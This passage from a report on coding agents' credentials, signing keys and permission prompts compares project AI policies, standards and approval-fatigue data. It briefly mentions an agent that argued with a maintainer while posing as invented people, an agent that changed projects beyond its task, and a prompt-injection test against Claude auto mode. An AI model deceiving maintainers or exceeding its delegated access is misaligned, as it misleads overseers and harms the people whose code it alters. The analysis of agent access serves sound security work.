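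The comparison with compilers is weaker than it sounds, because contributors who use a compiler submit the source code they wrote for review, while those who use a language model submit its output. Pinchart had also asked for disclosure, not a ban. But Torvalds is right that disclosure is a poor substitute for understanding, since a contributor can honestly add an "Assisted-by" line to a patch they can't explain.

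### Where other projects draw the line

Other projects have settled on very different rules.

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and its council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, another operating system, treats generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it, according to It's FOSS. That is slightly looser than the ban NetBSD is often said to have. System76 has banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The same report says NetBSD raised $120,000 in donations against a target of $50,000, but gives no evidence that donors were rewarding the rule.

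Mesa, a graphics driver project, accepts AI-generated code if the person submitting it understands it, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). This is close to Torvalds's position.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose that they used AI but forbids them to list it as a co-author or add an "Assisted-by" line, according to an LWN summary quoted in the kernel thread *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Reviewers therefore learn that AI was used, but the AI is not credited in the permanent history. The kernel now has a similar policy.

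| Project | Generated code | What the contributor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | Review it, sign off personally, and be open about how they made it |
| Kubernetes | Allowed | Disclose AI use, but not in a line that credits the AI |
| Mesa | Allowed | Understand it |
| NetBSD | Presumed tainted | Get written approval from the core developers first |
| Gentoo | Banned | Leave it out |
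| COSMIC | Banned | Leave it out |

These rules affect measurements of agent use. Robbes and colleagues searched for agents' commits partly by looking for co-author lines and similar labels, so a project that forbids those labels will appear to use agents less than it does.

The rules also give little guidance on whose identity an agent should commit under. Gentoo's ban applies to generated code whether the agent commits as itself or as the developer. Kubernetes keeps the AI's name out of the author credits, so the human contributor is the only visible author. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it removes a sign of AI involvement that Maya's investigator would have wanted.

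### Agents that submit work unasked

Some maintainers care less about who wrote the code than about whether a person was involved at all. Attendees at the 2025 summit agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. In the July thread *Re: [PATCH] Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, one participant proposed an explicit rule rejecting patches that a person had merely requested and sent on unchanged. It exempted trivial changes such as typo fixes, which people generated by machine long before language models. The current policy doesn't contain that wording, but it requires a person to review everything, which has much the same aim.

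Other projects have stopped accepting or rewarding certain outside submissions. The whiteboard tool tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders, and cURL, a program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security bugs after people flooded it with AI-generated ones. Both measures are easy to apply because neither project needs to work out who or what wrote a submission, but they also turn away people who did nothing wrong.

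### Which rules rest on honesty

Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, added a check for the "Assisted-by" line to the script that kernel contributors run on their patches before sending them. The check warned about a line in the wrong format but not about a missing one, because a script can't detect that a model was involved. For a while the submission rules also said that failing to disclose "may impede the acceptance of your work", in the words of *[PATCH] docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, but a maintainer could act on that only after finding out that a contributor had failed to disclose.

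The bans have the same weakness, because detectors like those that Horikawa and colleagues tested raise too many false alarms to be used for enforcement. If Gentoo rejected work because a detector flagged it, it could end up mostly accusing people who had followed the rule. In practice, Gentoo relies on contributors to be honest and on reviewers to notice when something looks wrong.

A contributor's understanding is easier to test, because a maintainer can ask why the code works as it does. The test is weaker if the contributor pastes the question into a language model and sends back the answer. According to iXBT, kernel developers already joke about bots talking to bots, and the agent in the AI Security Institute's case argued with a maintainer while posing as several invented people.

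Torvalds also suggests considering who sent a patch. According to Linux Stans, he told the summit that the real problem is patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to direct their tools. He said maintainers should give those patches low priority and make it harder for newcomers to contribute. A rule based on reputation has a drawback too, because some of the nearly 800 people who contributed for the first time in the 7.3 cycle may become maintainers.

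Rules about access don't have this problem, because GitHub can refuse a push to the main branch without anyone having to establish whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Against careless or dishonest contributors, restricting what an account can do is therefore more effective than asking who wrote the code. None of the policies above restricts access this way, although a project may do so in its repository settings.

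### SLSA and the second person

Many companies look to published frameworks such as SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary one from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Its source track has four levels, which grade how well a project controls changes to its code. Level 1 requires the project to keep its code in version control. Level 2 also requires it to preserve the history of its important branches, with a record of who changed them. Level 3 adds that the project must continuously enforce its own rules on those branches. Level 4 adds that two trusted people must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch.

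In SLSA, a trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised. Maya's approval of her own agent's pull request would therefore count as only one person's agreement, even if the agent had its own account. An approval from Copilot's AI reviewer wouldn't count as a second person's, so Maya would need her colleague to approve the pull request too to reach the fourth level.

SLSA doesn't require developers to sign their commits. A project can identify people through their accounts on a hosting site or through cryptographic signatures. If it chooses signatures, sharing a key with an agent makes the record of who made each change less reliable.

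### NIST and agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working more directly on the identity question, but its work is at an early stage. According to an April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementing any of them. Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The United States had no federal law on AI identity.

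Part of the difficulty is that "the agent's identity" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running copy, and the authority a person has delegated to it. The kernel's original "Assisted-by" line recorded the model. A signing key kept in one sandbox, like Lee's, identifies a particular configuration. GitLab's composite identity records whose authority the agent was using. An investigator of the 02:14 commit would have wanted all of these. No standard in the survey covers an agent's whole life, from set-up to retirement.

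Existing standards work for parts of the problem. SPIFFE, a system that issues short-lived credentials to running programs after checking what they are, is ready for production. OAuth 2.0, the usual way for one service to act for a user at another, handles a single step of delegation well but handles a chain of them badly. If Maya's agent hands part of a job to a second agent, and that agent hands part to a third, no widely deployed standard lets GitHub confirm that each had no more authority than Maya gave.

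Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone can't close these gaps and that the field needs basic research. That may be true for agents that cross company boundaries. Maya's case is simpler because she has one agent, one repository and one host, and tools already exist to give the agent a narrow identity. Yet a figure quoted in the survey suggests that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while the rest let them use shared keys or people's credentials.

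| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel policy on AI assistants | In force for kernel contributors | The sign-off line, review and responsibility |
| SLSA source track | Voluntary | Change history, identity and review by two people |
| NIST concept paper | Early proposal | Agent identity, without implementation guidance |
| IETF agent identity draft | Individual draft, security sections unfinished | Credentials for agents and their management |
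| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Voluntary | Ten security risks and ways to reduce them |

The binding laws in the survey cover other subjects. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties, and China's rules require labels on AI-generated content. No country had settled who is liable when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

Judging by these documents, nobody has published a general rule on whether a coding agent may use a developer's signing key. The draft standard by Kinne and colleagues defines the format of SSH signatures but not who may request one. An organisation that wants such a rule has to write its own. A short one could require that agents sign only with keys registered to their own accounts and that no person's key is available where an agent runs. The organisation could check the first requirement from the list of keys on each account. The second depends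 on how each developer has set up their laptop, so unless the organisation manages those machines, it will have to rely on what developers report.

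## What does withholding access cost, and when is it worth it?

An organisation that bans agents from using personal keys relies on its developers to follow the ban, which they are more likely to do if they can still get their work done. Developers who withhold access report stalled jobs, commits that their own rules reject, and so many prompts that they stop reading them. Some eventually remove the safeguard.

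### Work that waits for a touch

Suppose Maya keeps her signing key in her laptop's security chip, which requires her fingerprint for each signature. She starts an agent at home and goes to a café, leaving the laptop behind. When the agent tries to commit, the fingerprint request appears on the laptop. She can see it through screen sharing, but she can't touch the sensor to approve it.

She could connect to the laptop over SSH and forward the SSH agent from the device she is carrying. The signing request would then appear on that device, and its key would sign the commit. She would have to register a key for each device and make sure an AI agent session started in the morning can find a connection she opened in the afternoon. Or she can let the AI agent make unsigned commits and sign them all when she gets home, which also gives her a chance to read the changes first.

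Some developers depend on these interruptions. In *Could we get an option to force the SSH approval prompt* (2026), a user of the password manager 1Password says that an AI coding assistant has shell access to their repositories and that some of their SSH keys open production servers. They could refuse the assistant because every use of a key triggered a prompt. Then an update stopped bringing prompts from background programs to the front of the screen. The user now has 60 seconds to notice a small dot before the request fails with an error that doesn't mention a pending approval. They keep seeing people recommend a workaround, storing the keys as ordinary files, which any program running as the user could copy.

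Another 1Password user has the opposite complaint. In *Prompted every time I need to sign a git commit or tag* (2026), they say they get a prompt for every signature, even though they had set the program to ask only when it was locked or after four minutes. This frustrates them most when they rebase many commits.

A person can't practically approve every commit by touch when many agents work at once. The Bun project, which makes a program for running JavaScript, used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate its code into another programming language. The agents made 6,502 commits in 11 days, with a peak of 695 in one hour. At that peak, someone approving each commit would have had to touch a sensor about every five seconds, too often to read the changes. The agents worked on a separate branch, so a person could instead review and sign the combined result once.

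### When a signing rule shuts the agent out

The Safnet developer who imitated a Copilot commit in June 2025 also had a real Copilot pull request to accept. Their organisation required signed commits, but Copilot didn't sign its commits at the time. The developer could find no way to exempt Copilot, so they turned the rule off. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* concludes that the agent's help is worth relaxing the requirement.

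The organisation had code review, automated security scanning and good audit results, and the developer called signing "the least of our security measures". GitHub would still sign the final merge, and Microsoft didn't require signed commits either. The post adds that signing rules discourage casual contributors, and it tells readers to examine their own security before changing anything.

The decision was defensible for that organisation, since a reviewer may catch a bad change that a signature check would let through. But turning off the rule allowed unsigned commits from everyone, including anyone impersonating a colleague, which the developer had just shown was easy. Exempting only Copilot would have weakened protection less, and GitHub added that option later that year. Copilot has signed its own commits since April 2026, so the original reason for turning off the rule no longer applies,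 but anyone who turned it off in 2025 would have to remember to turn it back on.

Other teams keep the rule and lose time. In *Add GPG signing support for Vercel Agent code review commits*, Justin describes a team whose security policy requires signed commits. Vercel's AI reviewer suggests fixes that an engineer can apply with one click, but the resulting commits are unsigned. The team gets around this by combining the commits into one and force-pushing it, which "significantly slows down our team". The team may also lose the record of which changes the AI suggested.

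### How much access developers grant

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 53% restricted what their agents could access, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

In the survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to approve actions this way.

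Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Their sample wasn't representative, and they discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions for poor quality or suspected fraud, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

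Developers also relax their limits with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may be watching it instead of approving each step.

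Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" saved passwords in the files Apiiro found.

### How well do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A high rate is expected because most of the requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. They seem to consider plans more carefully than permission prompts.

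To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, blocked 89% of the same commands.

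Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and might have read more carefully on their own machines. Even so, the drop over a session fits what developers say about themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One said that reading requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". About a third of the survey respondents who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time.

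Some approval prompts are hard to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage or other trouble that agents caused to people's files. In 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

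The best argument for giving agents more freedom is that asking for approval slows work a lot and protects little if a tired developer catches only one dangerous command in twenty. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although they may have been more productive already, and more pull requests aren't necessarily more useful work.

But the argument is about prompts and doesn't extend to credentials. If Maya's agent has no key to her employer's repositories, it can't push to them, however tired she is. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test, and withholding the key would make some of those misses harmless. Maya can therefore cut the number of prompts more safely if she also cuts the agent's access.

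### Five ways to fix one bug

In a hypothetical case, Maya can write to 40 repositories and wants an agent to fix a bug in one of them. That repository accepts changes to its main branch only through a pull request approved by at least one person other than its author. Ten of the others have no rules for their main branches. Maya uses the same SSH key for logging in and signing, and her laptop signs every commit automatically.

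A developer could let the AI agent read her key file or use her forwarded SSH agent. She could give the AI agent a bot account with its own signing key, or a proxy that uses her GitHub token but allows pushes to only one branch. Or the AI agent could produce a patch for her to commit herself.

| Arrangement | Repositories it can change | Whose signature | Does access end with the session? | What still stands before the main branch | Human effort |
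|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's key file | 40 | Maya's | No, a copy works until she removes the key from GitHub | Each repository's own rules, and nothing in ten of them | Almost none |
| Forwarded SSH agent | 40 | Maya's | Yes, once she closes the connection | The same | Almost none, or a touch for each use |
| Bot account | 1 | The bot's | Only if its credentials expire | A pull request and one approval, which Maya can give | Set-up, then reading each pull request |
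| Proxy for one branch | 1 | None, unless the agent has its own signing key | Yes, if the proxy then rejects the agent's credential | The proxy, a pull request and a colleague's approval | Set-up, then reading each pull request |
| Patch that Maya commits | 0 | Maya's, on a change she can read first | There is no access to end | Maya, a pull request and a colleague's approval | Reading, committing and pushing every change |

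Replacing the forwarded SSH agent with the bot account reduces risk the most, by cutting the AI agent's access from 40 repositories to one. Most of the effort is in a one-time set-up. The narrower access protects Maya from an agent that goes beyond its task as well as from an attacker. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too.

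Forwarding the SSH agent is a smaller improvement on sharing the key file, since it prevents copying but leaves all 40 repositories within reach.

The choice between the bot account and the proxy is closer. The bot account makes the agent's work easier to recognise, while the proxy confines the agent to one branch and can cut off its access when the session ends. The approval rule also works better with the proxy here, because a pull request opened with Maya's token needs a colleague's approval. A proxy that used the bot's token would make the agent's work easy to recognise and still limit its access, but Maya could then approve the pull request alone.

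When the agent gives Maya a patch instead of pushing its own changes, she has more work each time. If the project's full tests run only on GitHub, she has to push each attempt, copy the errors back and wait for another patch. An agent that pushes through a proxy could try several fixes overnight and leave her one pull request to read in the morning.

Maya can reduce the inconvenience by letting the agent make unsigned commits on her laptop, so it can save its progress and she can undo a bad step. She can then combine the commits into one, read it, and sign it.

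### When the extra effort pays

A stricter arrangement is worth using if

$$\Delta p \times L > c$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much it lowers the chance of a harmful incident on each task, $L$ is the harm such an incident would do, and $c$ is the extra effort per task.

Suppose that committing a patch takes Maya five minutes longer than using the proxy. If the repository is a private experiment and the worst likely outcome is ten hours of rebuilding, the extra time is worthwhile only if using patches prevents at least one incident per 120 tasks. If the repository is a package that 4,000 people install, roughly the number of downloads of Cline's bad release, each person might spend two and a half hours checking a computer and replacing credentials, for a total of 10,000 hours. Using patches would then be worthwhile if it prevented at least one incident per 120,000 tasks.

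Nobody has measured $\Delta p$, so Maya can't calculate the answer. But she probably knows whether she is working on an experiment or a widely used package, and in this example that difference alone changes the threshold a thousandfold.

She may still choose badly if she counts only her own losses, because the five minutes are hers but most of the 10,000 hours belong to people who never agreed to the risk. Some developers do consider those people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving actions himself when the work touches other teams. An organisation can't count on every developer to do this. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy agents got, compared with only about 2% for differences between activities. The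 project should therefore set the rules for a widely used package, instead of leaving them to whoever starts the agent.

An incident is more likely when an agent reads text written by strangers, although newer models are better at resisting instructions planted in it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. But even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. It could be higher still, because the attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios and so probably weren't independent. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. These results aren't enough reason to give a maintainer's key to an agent that reads hundreds of public reports about a popular package.

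$L$ is smaller when a mistake can be undone. Maya can delete a bad branch in seconds, but she can't recall a release from the computers that have installed it. Developers already consider this when they set limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of those asked about permissions were more willing to grant read-only access, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Git can undo many mistakes, but mainly in committed work. Early in Bun's rewrite, agents sharing one folder got in each other's way by running Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, until the developer told them to stop using those commands.

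For a private experiment with no secrets and no outside text, Maya could reasonably let an agent push straight to the main branch with a credential that works only for that repository. For the login library, a proxy and a colleague's approval would suit most changes, and she could commit changes to the certificate code and the release workflow herself. Giving the agent her key file is hard to justify unless her account can reach almost nothing else.

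Maya should set up the narrower access before she needs it. Participants told Salerno and colleagues that they approve requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, and one described skipping review with three hours left before a deadline. Maya would probably use whatever access the agent already had if her deadline were that close.
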